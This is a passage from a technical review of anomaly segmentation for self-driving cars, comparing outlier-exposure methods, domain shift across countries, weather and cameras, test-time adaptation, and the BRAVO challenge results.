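High uncertainty does not always mean an anomaly, as the kerb shows. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, therefore give the network an extra class, K+1, with which it can abstain from choosing a known one. The usual loss for abstention is

$$\ell = -\log\Big(p_y + \frac{p_{K+1}}{a}\Big)$$

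where a is the penalty for abstaining. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 10% for its labelled class and 80% for abstaining. The loss is 1.71 if a is 10, but only 0.11 if a is 1. Their method, PEBAL, adapts the penalty to each pixel's energy. Training pushes the energy up on stand-in pixels, and high energy lowers the penalty, so abstaining is cheap on a pasted crate and expensive on ordinary road.

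DenseHybrid combines a classifier with a density. The network learns an extra output for the probability that a pixel is a stand-in, and the score adds the energy from the class logits:

$$s = \log p(\text{unknown} \mid x) - \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}$$

Each term can detect objects that the other misses. For example, the classifier may fail on an object unlike any stand-in, but the object's logits may still be low.

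Training on stand-ins does not guarantee good detection. PEBAL, which uses them, reached an AP of 64.4 on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images but only 4.98 on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, where plain softmax without stand-ins reached 15.72.

### Losses for networks that propose regions

RbA scores a pixel by the sum of the votes it receives from the known classes. During training with pasted objects, each pasted pixel adds the loss

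$$\Big(\max\big(0,\; 5 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\tanh(q_k)\big)\Big)^2$$

Votes cannot be negative, so the maximum never takes effect and the loss cannot fall below 25, its value for a pixel with no votes. The loss therefore just pushes all votes on pasted objects towards zero. This probably explains why Nayal and colleagues found that any positive constant worked about as well as 5.

Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Mask2Anomaly*, define the score f as one minus the highest class score and train it with a margin. A known pixel should cost ½f² and a pasted one ½ max(0, 0.75 − f)², so known pixels move towards 0 and pasted ones above 0.75. (The printed formula uses f − 1 in place of f, which would also reward low class scores on known pixels, so it probably contains a slip.)

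Mask2Anomaly then sets the score to zero wherever the network assigns high confidence to a background class other than road, such as sky or building. This removes many false alarms, but it would also zero the score of an obstacle that the network labels as a wall with high confidence.

EAM and UNO build on the "void" output of Mask2Former. As Shoeb and colleagues describe them, EAM trains all masks to avoid the stand-ins and combines anomaly scores from whole regions with scores from single pixels. UNO extends EAM with a separate output trained to recognise the stand-ins, and averages that output's score with the void score.

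### Leaving the network untouched

All these methods change weights that the known classes also depend on. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, instead freeze the whole segmentation network and add a small module called UEM. It reads the features of a frozen DINOv2 backbone and learns two outputs, one for stand-ins (p_out) and one for normal pixels of any class (p_in). The score combines them with the frozen network's highest logit:

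$$s = \log p_{\text{out}} - \log p_{\text{in}} - \max_k f_k$$

A binary loss trains this score directly on pasted COCO objects. The module adds 788,000 weights to a network that has 101 million. Known-class accuracy cannot fall because the frozen network still produces the labels.

The derivation of the score starts from the highest log softmax probability and drops the normalising term because it does not affect which class is predicted. But that term differs between pixels, so dropping it changes the score from the softmax confidence to the maximum logit.

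One objection to plain density scores is that re-encoding the data can move an outlier into a dense region. Dividing one density by another also avoids this problem, because Chan and colleagues show that re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, the full ratio reached an AP of 79.02, compared with 63.53 for the output for stand-ins alone and 15.00 for the density of normal pixels alone. FPR95 was 1.62%, 3.76% and 40.70%, respectively.

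DINOv2 alone does not explain this result. With the same backbone, PEBAL's score reached an AP of 51.11 on these images and RbA's reached 49.78. But on the 60 web photographs in Road Anomaly, an older set, PEBAL matched UEM, with an AP of 92.98 against 92.86.

Such a ratio can still give rare known classes scores similar to those of unknown objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* addresses this with an evidential classifier, which estimates both probabilities and how much evidence supports them.

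*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) applies the ratio to whole segments. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), the predecessor of SAM 2, outlines everything it finds at a regular grid of points on the road. The method compares each segment's vector of 2,048 features with 10,000 stored vectors of free road and 10,000 of obstacles, and averages its similarity to the five nearest in each set. A segment counts as an obstacle if it is at least as similar to the obstacles as to the road, so no threshold needs tuning. The stored obstacles are real ones that a test vehicle recorded, not pasted ones.

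The method finds large obstacles cleanly but misses small ones that lie between the grid points. On LostAndFound-NoKnown it had the highest mean F1 in the comparison, 72.6, but its FPR95 was 100%. More than 5% of the obstacle pixels fell outside every obstacle segment and counted as road by default, so catching 95% of obstacle pixels required flagging every pixel.

### The gain and the price

The cleanest measurement of the gain comes from Shoeb and colleagues, who varied only whether the network was trained on stand-ins. They computed softmax entropy on a DINOv2 network before and after training it to maximize entropy on COCO objects. On the obstacle track, AP rose from 42.73 to 81.51, FPR95 fell from 4.27% to 0.99% and mean F1 rose from 15.04 to 38.92.

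For RbA, the same survey reports that AP rose from 87.85 to 95.12 and FPR95 fell from 3.33% to 0.08%. In a frame with 820,000 road pixels, that reduces the number of falsely flagged pixels from about 27,300 to about 660. At the FPR95 threshold, the detector catches about 2,400 obstacle pixels in an average frame, so the share of flagged pixels that belong to obstacles rises from 8% to 78%.

The pasted objects may not account for all of the improvement. The original RbA paper reports an AP of 91.8 and an FPR95 of 0.5% after the same kind of training with the Swin-B backbone. According to the survey, RbA used the larger Swin-L, which may explain the higher figures. If so, about four of the seven points of AP come from training on the pasted objects.

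The next table gives the obstacle-track results that the survey lists, ordered by AP.

| Method | Trained on stand-ins | AP | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 95.12 | 0.08% | 57.44 |
| UEM | Yes | 94.38 | 0.10% | 43.30 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 93.22 | 0.20% | 68.15 |
| UNO | Yes | 93.19 | 0.16% | 77.65 |
| EAM | Yes | 92.87 | 0.52% | 75.58 |
| Segment-level ratio | Yes, real obstacles | 92.00 | 0.20% | 78.40 |
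| PixOOD | No | 88.90 | 0.30% | 50.82 |
| RbA | No | 87.85 | 3.33% | 50.42 |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 87.08 | 0.24% | 50.72 |
| Entropy maximization | Yes | 85.07 | 0.75% | 48.51 |
| PEBAL | Yes | 4.98 | 12.68% | 5.54 |

AP and mean F1 rank the leading methods differently. RbA is first by AP but fifth by F1, while the segment-level ratio is sixth by AP and first by F1. UNO's AP is two points lower than RbA's, but its F1 is twenty points higher. Pixel scores can rank pixels almost perfectly and still break an obstacle into fragments after thresholding, whereas scoring by segment keeps each segment whole. F1 also depends more than AP on how the detector produces its final masks. The paper on segment-level ratios lists UEM's F1 as 67.2 instead of 43.3, with the same AP to one decimal place.

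Stand-ins are not always necessary. PixOOD, which uses none, beats three methods that use them. On the anomaly track, where objects are large, *Maskomaly* (2023) reached an AP of 93.35 without training on stand-ins, almost equal to EAM's 93.75. However, Maskomaly's developers used images containing unknown objects to help pick its special queries.

Training on stand-in objects lowers accuracy on the known classes. In the experiments by Shoeb and colleagues, mIoU fell by 1.6 points with entropy maximization and by 2.5 points with RbA. The original RbA paper reports almost no loss for RbA, from 82.25% to 82.20%, while PEBAL and DenseHybrid on the same network fell to 75.32% and 80.27%. The two RbA results may differ because the teams retrained different amounts of the network.

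A loss of two points matters because a car meets pedestrians and bicycles far more often than lost tyres. A drop of 1.6 points in the average over 19 classes could also mean that one class lost 30 points, rather than that every class lost a little.

Using the alarm also introduces errors. *DenseHybrid* (2022) measured the effect on StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes, by letting the thresholded anomaly score override the class labels. Counting false alarms and missed unknown objects as errors lowered mIoU from 63.0% to 45.8%.

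### Whether a trained-on object is still unknown

Shoeb and colleagues ask whether objects are still truly out-of-distribution once a network has trained on them. Spelled out, the objection runs as follows:

1. A test of unknown-object detection should use objects unlike anything the network has learned to flag.
2. Outlier exposure teaches the network to flag many kinds of object outside the 19 classes.
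3. Some test objects resemble these stand-ins.
4. A good test result therefore partly measures recognition of familiar things, and may not carry over to objects unlike the stand-ins.

The second premise is true by construction, and its effect is visible in the uncertainty formula from the first section. If every plausible network has learned to give a crate equal probabilities for all 19 classes, each prediction has an entropy of about 4.2 bits, and so does their average. The epistemic part is zero because the networks all make the same prediction, having learned to treat the crate as a familiar case whose correct answer is "unsure".

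The third premise holds for only some objects. Chan and colleagues note that the test images contain dogs, which share features with the cats in their COCO selection, but also traffic cones, a bloated plastic bag and styrofoam, which they count as truly unknown.

Defenders of outlier exposure reject the step to the fourth statement. They argue that the network learns a general notion of an object on the road, not a list of specific objects. According to the paper on segment-level ratios, an obstacle only has to resemble the stored obstacles more than it resembles free road. This is plausible on asphalt, where almost anything solid stands out, but less so against a cluttered house front.

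Results with artificial stand-ins support the defence only for objects on the road. NFlowJS, which generates its stand-ins with a normalizing flow, reached an AP of 85.6 on the obstacle track but only 56.9 on the anomaly track, where objects can be anywhere in the image.

The choice of stand-ins also matters. Chan and colleagues found that networks trained on the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes failed to generalise to Lost and Found, which they attribute to a lack of variety. Rai and colleagues list an AP of 10.44 on the obstacle track for a classifier trained on these objects, below plain softmax. Fitting the stand-ins too closely can reduce accuracy too. When the segment-level method used normalizing flows instead of nearest neighbours, the flows separated the training examples best, but AP on the obstacle track fell from 92.0 to 77.1.

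To find out what the network learns from the stand-in objects, researchers would have to train the same network several times and vary only those objects. One version would leave out every kind of object that appears in the test, and a control would leave out the same number of kinds that do not appear in it. If the first version did much worse than the control, the network would mostly be recognising what it had seen, whereas equal results would mean it had learned something more general.

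In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with detectors that draw boxes instead of scoring pixels. They asked ChatGPT for objects unusual on a street and used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to paint them into street photographs. A second model checked each result, because the generator sometimes painted a new car instead of the requested object, such as a penguin. Trained on these images, their best detector reached a box AP of 57.6 on the obstacle images of OoDIS, compared with 48.5 for the best earlier method.

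Of the 90 kinds of object on ChatGPT's list, 20 also appeared in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered one detector's AP on Lost and Found from 32.0 to 30.5, while removing 20 unrelated kinds lowered it to 31.5. For a second detector, AP fell from 29.2 to 25.6 without the overlapping kinds and to 25.1 without the unrelated ones. Removing unrelated kinds therefore hurt about as much as removing the overlapping ones, which suggests that the list's benefit did not come mainly from its overlap with the test sets.

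The same paper also shows that the loss of AP on the known classes can be small. Training with a quarter of the painted objects gave the first detector most of the gain on the obstacle images, with an AP of 46.4, compared with 48.7 for the full set and 12.0 for none. It lowered AP on the known classes by 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the full set.

The experiment does not fully answer the objection. Both detectors started from weights trained on large collections of labelled objects, including COCO for the first detector, so they had probably already learned to find many of the removed objects. Leaving out dogs while keeping a similar animal is also a weaker test than it seems. The differences are small too, and the first detector's AP on Lost and Found varies between 29.8 and 32.2 across the paper's tables. A stricter test would use pixel scores, a backbone that was not trained on the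 removed kinds of object, and several training runs for each set of stand-ins.

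## What night, bad weather and unfamiliar roads do to the scores

A network trained with pasted objects as examples of anomalies still learns what a normal road looks like from Cityscapes, whose photographs show European streets in good weather. At night, in snow or in other countries, the road itself looks different from those photographs, so the anomaly score may rise even where there is no obstacle.

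### A new object or a familiar scene that looks different

A semantic shift occurs when a new kind of object appears. If the classes stay the same and only the look of the images changes, the shift is called a covariate shift or domain shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and used at night. An obstacle detector should react to new objects but not to the darkness.

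Domain shift changes the distribution of images but not the list of classes. A new kind of object adds a class and also changes the distribution, because no training image contains it. A score that measures only how rare an image region is will therefore rise in both cases.

At night, wet asphalt mirrors headlights and shop signs and is almost black in between. The road logit depends on features that match dry, evenly lit asphalt. If those features weaken, the maximum logit falls and entropy may rise. A density score rises because few training vectors lie near those of the wet road. Training on stand-in obstacles teaches a network to separate pasted objects from Cityscapes streets. A wet road at night belongs to neither group, so the training does not determine its score. In a mask-based network, the road mask may cover only part of the surface, and RbA then treats the rest as rejected by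 all classes.

Darkness can also lower the scores of obstacles. A black tyre on unlit asphalt may have nearly the same features as the asphalt and therefore get a low score.

A small rise in the scores of road pixels can cause many false alarms. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the alarm threshold is 3. In a frame with 820,000 road pixels, about 1,100 exceed the threshold. If rain raises the mean to 2, about 130,000 do. AP and FPR95 would not change if the obstacles' scores rose by the same amount, since both depend only on how the pixels in the test set rank against each other. They can therefore understate how much a change of weather affects a car with a fixed threshold.

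*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) provides evidence that density scores react strongly to the scene. Gaussian-mixture and nearest-neighbour scores identified images of Indian roads almost perfectly. Two other networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, found new kinds of object but were much worse at recognising these images. Density is a good sign that a whole scene is unfamiliar, which makes it harder to use for finding one unfamiliar object there.

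### From Lost and Found to the obstacle track

The problem first appeared when Chan and colleagues ran the same detectors on two benchmarks. LostAndFound-NoKnown was recorded in the same country as Cityscapes, with the same camera set-up. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has road surfaces that Cityscapes hardly covers.

| Score | AP, NoKnown | AP, obstacle track | FPR95, NoKnown | FPR95, obstacle track |
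|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 30.1 | 15.7 | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 20.9 | 12.9% | 13.1% |
| Embedding density | 61.7 | 0.8 | 10.4% | 46.4% |
| Entropy maximization | 77.9 | 85.1 | 9.7% | 0.8% |

Chan and colleagues attribute the drop in scores for the Mahalanobis distance and embedding density to domain shift, as both methods rely on statistics of the Cityscapes images. But NoKnown and the obstacle track also differ in how much road they count. Obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels in both sets, while normal road makes up 15.3% in NoKnown and 39.1% in the obstacle track. At the same recall and false positive rate, a detector therefore produces about two and a half times as many false pixels per obstacle pixel in the obstacle track. This alone would lower a precision of 30% to about 14%, which is roughly what happened to the AP of maximum softmax.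 Its FPR95, which does not depend on these proportions, halved, so the softmax result is not evidence that domain shift does harm.

For embedding density, the same arithmetic would only lower a precision of 62% to about 39%, but its AP is 0.8, close to the 0.3 of a random score. Something other than the amount of road must have caused most of this fall.

Unfamiliar asphalt is the most likely cause of the difference in scores between Lost and Found and the obstacle track, but the comparison cannot prove it because the camera and the objects also changed. Lost and Found has seven types of object, and the obstacle track has 31. Object size is a less likely cause than it may seem, because the average obstacle covers 0.08% of the image in Lost and Found and 0.10% in the obstacle track, although sizes vary more in the obstacle track.

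### The same test images, two training sets

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* removes most of these confounders. Its dataset, ISSU, includes a training set from Indian roads as well as test sets. Researchers can train a detector once on Indian streets and once on Cityscapes, then run both versions on the same test images, so the objects, light and camera stay the same.

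The training set has 3,436 images, none with unknown objects. Of these, 2,690 show daylight and 746 show what the dataset calls low light, which includes rain, fog and dawn. The static test set has 848 daylight and 132 low-light images. Another test set has 103 short clips from a consumer dashcam, with 1,140 labelled frames. The paper counts 868 of these frames as day and 270 as low light.

An object counts as unknown if it fits none of the 19 classes and lies on the road or within two metres of it. Examples are tyres, water tanks, animals, heaps of sand and deep potholes. Auto-rickshaws fit none of the classes either, but they are so common in India that the labels mark them as void. The test therefore does not penalize a detector for flagging every rickshaw, even though a car that braked for each one would be impractical in a city like Delhi.

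The next table gives AP and FPR95 on the static test set, first for whole images and then for the road surface alone.

| Detector | Whole image, Indian training | Whole image, Cityscapes training | Road only, Indian training | Road only, Cityscapes training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA with pasted objects | 79.1 / 3.9% | 56.4 / 80.7% | 95.8 / 1.7% | 76.1 / 68.9% |
| UNO | 71.4 / 3.0% | 55.5 / 92.9% | 94.0 / 1.2% | 66.3 / 90.8% |
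| PixOOD | 20.3 / 39.4% | 11.4 / 73.7% | 93.1 / 4.3% | 92.3 / 5.1% |
| JSRNet | 4.2 / 56.1% | 3.6 / 55.7% | 85.7 / 8.4% | 80.7 / 11.9% |

Replacing the Indian training images with Cityscapes cost RbA 23 points of AP on whole images. Its FPR95 rose from 3.9% to 80.7%.

That figure understates the detector's overall performance because it describes only the hardest objects. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal pixels, the Cityscapes version detects 79% of the unknown pixels, compared with 95.9% for the Indian version. Both RbA and UNO reach about 80% recall while flagging at most 15% of normal pixels. Lowering the threshold further barely raises recall until it flags large parts of the image, because some objects have scores as low as ordinary road or house fronts.

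### Why PixOOD wins on the road and loses elsewhere

PixOOD is far behind the mask-based networks on whole images, even with training on Indian data, but far ahead of them with Cityscapes training when only the road is scored. The two kinds of detector make different mistakes, and scoring only the road removes only the kind PixOOD makes.

PixOOD scores each patch by itself, so it raises scattered false alarms on shopfronts, crowds and traffic. Evaluating only the road area removes them and lowers the FPR95 of the Cityscapes version from 73.7% to 5.1%. UNO trained on Cityscapes mainly misses objects. Misses on the road still count, so its FPR95 only falls from 92.9% to 90.8%. Mask-based networks probably miss whole objects because they classify whole regions. If a mask for a known class covers a heap of sand, every pixel of the heap gets a low anomaly score.

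The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* adds that road surfaces look similar across countries, at least compared with buildings and traffic. The road is therefore the easiest part of an Indian street for a score that measures distance from the training images. This is consistent with embedding density failing on the obstacle track, where the gravel and brick differ more from German asphalt than Indian roads do.

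The methods in this comparison also use different backbones. PixOOD uses the large DINOv2 model, while RbA and UNO use Swin networks pretrained on ImageNet. DINOv2 may explain part of PixOOD's lead, but the advantage of scoring pixels on the road does not depend on it. JSRNet and DaCUP use a much older network and were trained on Cityscapes, yet JSRNet kept an AP of 80.7 on the road and DaCUP kept 86.0, above RbA's 76.1 and UNO's 66.3.

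A car can only use this advantage if its segmentation network can still outline the road in the unfamiliar scene.

### A different camera

Changing the camera can worsen scores even when the country stays the same. RbA with pasted objects, trained on Indian images from better cameras, reached an AP of 79.1 on the static images but only 37.7 on the dashcam clips, and its FPR95 rose from 3.9% to 29.4%. This drop in AP is larger than the one from training on images from another continent.

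PixOOD again lost less AP than RbA on the road surface, falling from 93.1 to 83.1 while RbA fell from 95.8 to 57.2. PixOOD did equally well on the clips after Cityscapes training, with an AP of 84.3.

The camera alone does not explain the lower scores. The clips contain different objects, a larger share of low-light frames and a smaller share of unknown pixels (1.2% of the image instead of 2.2%). Having fewer unknown pixels lowers AP by itself. The networks also got worse at segmenting the known classes. RbA's mean intersection over union on those classes fell from 72.9% to 57.8%, so poor image quality harmed the label map as well as the anomaly score.

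### Low light, fog and snow

The dataset's paper also breaks down the whole-image results by lighting conditions. The figures below are for the static test set, and all the detectors were trained on Indian images.

| Detector | AP, day | AP, low light | FPR95, day | FPR95, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA without pasted objects | 77.06 | 67.99 | 5.59% | 97.44% |
| RbA with pasted objects | 79.64 | 75.40 | 3.44% | 74.38% |
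| PEBAL with pasted objects | 65.39 | 58.92 | 3.71% | 16.92% |
| PixOOD | 34.24 | 5.63 | 32.46% | 60.59% |

RbA with pasted objects loses only four points of AP, but its FPR95 rises more than twentyfold. Most unknown pixels still rank above the normal ones, which keeps AP high, but at least a twentieth of them do not. With only 132 low-light images, a few large missed objects could account for that twentieth, so the 74% FPR95 is an uncertain estimate. PEBAL's score reached only 17% on the same images with the same architecture. RbA's mean F1 over objects, which gives large objects no extra weight, fell from 22.14 to 12.30, so the loss isn't confined to a few large objects.

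More than a fifth of these networks' training images show low light, so the loss in performance cannot come only from unfamiliarity. Headlight glare and raindrops on the windscreen also hide information that training cannot restore. But the paper's low-light images come largely from a separate collection, IDD-AW, which may differ from the daylight images in more than the light.

There is less evidence for snow and deep night. Chan and colleagues took 85 images of night and extreme weather for the obstacle track but left them out of their main results. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) ran detectors trained on German streets on another set of Indian road images and observed many false alarms from every method, and even more at night, but it gives no figures. *ClimaOoD* (2025) used artificial scenes to test four detectors across weather conditions. All got worse in bad weather, and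 the largest losses, 3 to 5 points of AP, came in tunnels and at night. These losses are small compared with PixOOD's in ISSU, which may well be because generated night scenes are cleaner than real ones seen through a wet windscreen.

Fog can reduce an anomaly score to chance level. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) altered the 30 public images of Fishyscapes Static with artificial fog, colour changes and blur, applying each to an image with a probability of one half. PEBAL's AP fell from 92.08 to 57.02, and its FPR95 rose from 1.52% to 97.17%. Blur and colour changes did little harm on their own, with APs of 89.46 and 81.93. Fog alone cut AP to 1.58 and the area under the ROC curve to 48%, slightly below chance. The mixed set probably kept a higher AP because about half of its images had no fog.

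### Adapting the network while driving

ATTA stands for anomaly-aware test-time adaptation, a method that adjusts the network to every image it receives. It works in two stages.

The first stage uses batch normalization, a layer type in many convolutional networks. During training, each such layer records the mean and variance of every feature, and during driving it subtracts that mean and divides by the standard deviation. Fog shifts the features, so the stored values no longer fit. ATTA computes the mean μ(x) and variance for the new image, measures how far they lie from the stored ones in all layers, and converts this distance into a probability P that the scene is unfamiliar. It then mixes the two:

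$$\hat\mu = P\,\mu(x) + (1-P)\,\mu_{\text{train}}$$

The variance follows the same rule. Suppose a feature averaged 5 on training streets, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 2 in fog. The layer would turn an ordinary foggy road pixel with a value of 2 into −3, a very unusual input for the layers above. With P = 0.9, the new mean is 2.3 and the pixel comes out near −0.3. On a clear day P is close to zero, so the network barely changes.

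The second stage retrains the last block of the network for one step on each image. Anomaly scores within an image tend to form two clusters, a large one for known pixels and a small one for unknown pixels. ATTA fits a bell curve to each cluster and uses the curves to convert each score into the probability that the pixel is unknown. It treats pixels below 0.3 as known and those above 0.6 as unknown, and trains the network to become more certain about both groups. It restores the original weights before the next image.

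On the altered Fishyscapes images, ATTA restored PEBAL's AP to 87.14 and its FPR95 to 2.94%. Mean intersection over union on known classes also recovered, from 58.83% to 85.64%. These results are somewhat inflated because Gao and colleagues used the same images to choose ATTA's settings. The obstacle track gives stronger evidence because the benchmark keeps its labels private. On that track, PEBAL's AP rose from 5.0 to 76.5 and its FPR95 fell from 12.7% to 2.8%. Since ATTA adds no new examples of unknown objects, this recovery is better evidence that unfamiliar roads caused PEBAL's failure than the comparison of two benchmarks is.

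Most of the gain comes from the normalization. On the photographs in Road Anomaly, PEBAL's AP rose from 45.10 to 55.81 with the first stage, normalization, alone, to 48.11 with the second alone and to 59.05 with both. FPR95 was still 33.6% with both stages. ATTA also improves a weak score only slightly, raising the maximum logit's AP on the same photographs from 18.98 to 23.96.

ATTA needs 2.7 seconds per Cityscapes-sized image on a 2017 graphics card, compared with 1.2 seconds for the plain network. A car at 50 km/h covers nearly 38 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 17 in 1.2. Skipping the check for an unfamiliar scene reduces the time to 1.5 seconds, which would suit a drive through steady fog. ATTA also nearly triples peak memory use. Its second stage assumes that every frame contains unknown pixels, but most frames on a real drive contain no obstacle. The pixels it treats as unknown might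 then be a puddle, and the retraining could make the network more certain that the puddle is an obstacle. The more effective stage relies on batch normalization, which backbones such as Swin and DINOv2 do not use, so it does not carry over directly to the strongest current detectors.

### Training on altered scenes

Another remedy is to prepare the network in advance, most obviously by altering the training images so that it learns to ignore changes in colour and light. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Generalize or Detect?* that this can damage the anomaly score. They used 200 street photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness, into which an image generator had painted unknown objects. Random colour changes, blur and similar alterations in training raised accuracy on known classes from 46.89% to 48.60%, but the AP for unknown objects fell from an already useless 3.92 to 2.09, and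 FPR95 rose from 55.50% to 72.79%. Training a network to be confident despite unusual appearances can also make it more confident about unusual objects.

A network trained only on pasted objects becomes uncertain about anything unusual, such as a car in a rare colour. Gao and colleagues therefore train the network on pictures that combine unexpected objects with changes in place, weather and time of day. They take the label map of a Cityscapes scene, add the outline of an object from ADE20K, and use an image generator to make a new picture from the map. A text prompt names one of 100 cities, a type of weather, and day or night. Automatic checks reject pictures in which the object is missing or has turned into something ordinary.

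The training loss then compares scores instead of fixing their values. With the settings for Mask2Former, it asks for these gaps:

1. An unknown object should score at least 0.7 above known pixels in the original photographs.
2. It should score at least 0.5 above known pixels in the altered scenes.
3. Known pixels in an altered scene should score at most 0.2 above the same pixels in the original.

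Suppose a crate scores 0.9, dry road 0.1 and the same road repainted as a wet night 0.6. The crate is far enough above the dry road, but only 0.3 above the wet one, which breaks the second rule, and the wet road is 0.5 above the dry one, which breaks the third. Training pushes the wet road's score down and leaves the crate high. (The printed formula for the third rule reverses the sign of the margin and would push altered scenes below the originals, so it probably contains a slip.)

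On the 200 photographs, the method reached an AP of 90.42 and an FPR95 of 0.46% with Mask2Former, compared with 73.77 and 3.60% for Mask2Anomaly. Simply combining pasted objects with random alterations gave 82.82 and 0.79%, so just over half of the AP gain is possible without an image generator. On the obstacle track, the method reached 95.29 and 0.07%, about equal to the best detectors in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, though the method uses a much smaller backbone.

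In the weather test, a generator made both the training objects and the test objects, so the network may partly detect traces of the generator. A result from Gao and colleagues is consistent with this. On Fishyscapes Static, whose objects are pasted, Mask2Anomaly did better after training on pasted objects (an AP of 90.54) than on generated ones (85.70). Such traces cannot explain the whole gain, because generated training images also raised AP from 69.41 to 76.56 on the real photographs of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, although FPR95 worsened slightly, from 9.46% to 10.17%.

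The generator draws some things badly, including small and distant objects, which are the obstacles a car most needs to find early. Segmentation at night also remains largely unsolved. Mean intersection over union on known classes was about 70% in fog, but only 35.4% at night for the better of the two versions. A network that labels dark streets this poorly cannot provide a reliable road outline, however good its anomaly score is.

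### The BRAVO challenge

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that tested networks on both bad weather and unknown objects. It drew nearly 100 submissions. One track allowed only Cityscapes for training, and the other allowed up to seven datasets, including Indian, American and simulated streets. Each network had to give a label and a confidence for every pixel.

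The organisers computed two scores. The semantic score measures whether the labels are right and whether confidence is lower where the labels are wrong. It covers ACDC, a set of real photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness, as well as Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops, flares and other changes. The other score measures whether confidence is low on unknown objects. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the two, so a network must do well on both to get a high index.

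*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) describes the simple design that won the Cityscapes track. The team put a single linear layer on top of DINOv2, retrained the whole network on Cityscapes and used the maximum softmax probability as the confidence. Their entry had an index of 77.9, compared with 61.2 for the best entry from another team in the official summary. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they also tested a small network of the same type pretrained on ImageNet. It reached an AP of 30.0 for unknown objects, while the small DINOv2 reached 58.9.

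Better detection of unknown objects was not associated with better behaviour in bad weather. Across all submissions, the semantic and unknown-object scores were practically uncorrelated (R = −0.05). Kerssies and colleagues' network with a Mask2Former decoder in place of the linear layer got their best score on the SegmentMeIfYouCan images, 94.4 against 89.9 for the winning version, but on ACDC it scored 49.1 against 67.3. Its labels were the most accurate of all their versions, but its confidence was a poor guide to which labels were wrong, so in fog or darkness it would make its mistakes with high confidence.

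More varied training data did not help either. The best entry in the mixed track reached an index of 62.6, well below the winner of the Cityscapes track. Vu and colleagues call this their most surprising finding. The teams used different networks in the two tracks, so the result does not prove that extra data is useless. However, the choice of pretrained backbone clearly mattered more in this competition.

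A network could win BRAVO without ever having to find an unknown object at night or in the rain, which is the case that matters most here. BRAVO computes the unknown-object score only on the SegmentMeIfYouCan images and on Cityscapes scenes with objects painted in.

### Training on local roads

The ISSU results strongly support the simplest remedy, which is to collect training images where the car will drive. With Indian training images and no new algorithm, FPR95 on whole images fell from 80.7% to 3.9% for RbA and from 92.9% to 3.0% for UNO. BRAVO's disappointing mixed track does not contradict this, because its extra images came from all over the world, while the ISSU training images came from the roads in the test.

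Local data takes a lot of work to prepare, however. Seven annotators worked on the ISSU labels for two months, after training until their labels agreed with the Cityscapes classes 95% of the time. They also had to find images containing unknown objects and exclude them from the training set, because a network trained to treat an unlabelled tyre as part of the road learns to ignore tyres. A carmaker would have to repeat some of this work for each new region.

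The benefit of local training is also limited to what the collected data covers. RbA's AP fell by half on the dashcam footage from the same country, and its FPR95 in low light was still 74%, although the training set contained 746 low-light images. Local training suits a vehicle with a fixed camera and a fixed area of operation, such as a shuttle bus, better than a private car that may be driven in other countries and in bad weather.

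## Turning a score map into an alarm

A car's planner needs a yes or a no, but an anomaly detector returns a number for every pixel. A typical pipeline gets from one to the other in five steps:

1. Find the road and ignore the scores everywhere else.
2. Flag every road pixel whose score exceeds a threshold.
3. Join neighbouring flagged pixels into components.
4. Drop components that are too small to matter.
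5. Raise the alarm only if a component persists over several frames.

An error in an early step is hard to correct later. For example, if the road outline leaves out a crate, no threshold will detect it.

### Finding the road

As Shoeb and colleagues point out, the road outline in a car often comes from a separate network. That network can draw the outline too narrow or too wide.

A tight outline of the road can exclude the obstacle itself, since a network that labels a crate as wall leaves it out of the road region. Filling holes in that region restores a crate in the middle of the lane, but not one at the kerb, which makes a dent in the outline instead of a hole.

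A wide road outline includes hedges, parked cars and house fronts. De Martino and colleagues tested the extreme case of having no outline. They evaluated their small version of PixOOD on Lost and Found twice, once on the road region and once on the whole frame, where every pixel outside the labelled obstacles counted as normal.

| Backbone | AP, road only | FPR95, road only | AP, whole frame | FPR95, whole frame |
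|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 87.46 | 1.81% | 0.20 | 70.49% |
| DINOv3, small | 78.86 | 14.61% | 0.31 | 62.11% |

An AP of 0.20 is close to useless, as a random score would reach about 0.12, the percentage of obstacle pixels in the images.

Part of the collapse comes from the larger number of normal pixels. Labelled road makes up 15.3% of the image, so scoring the whole frame multiplies the number of normal pixels by about 6.5. At a precision of 87%, there are 0.14 falsely flagged pixels for each correctly flagged one. Multiplying that ratio by 6.5 gives 0.94, or a precision of 52%. If off-road pixels had behaved like road pixels, AP would therefore have fallen to around 50.

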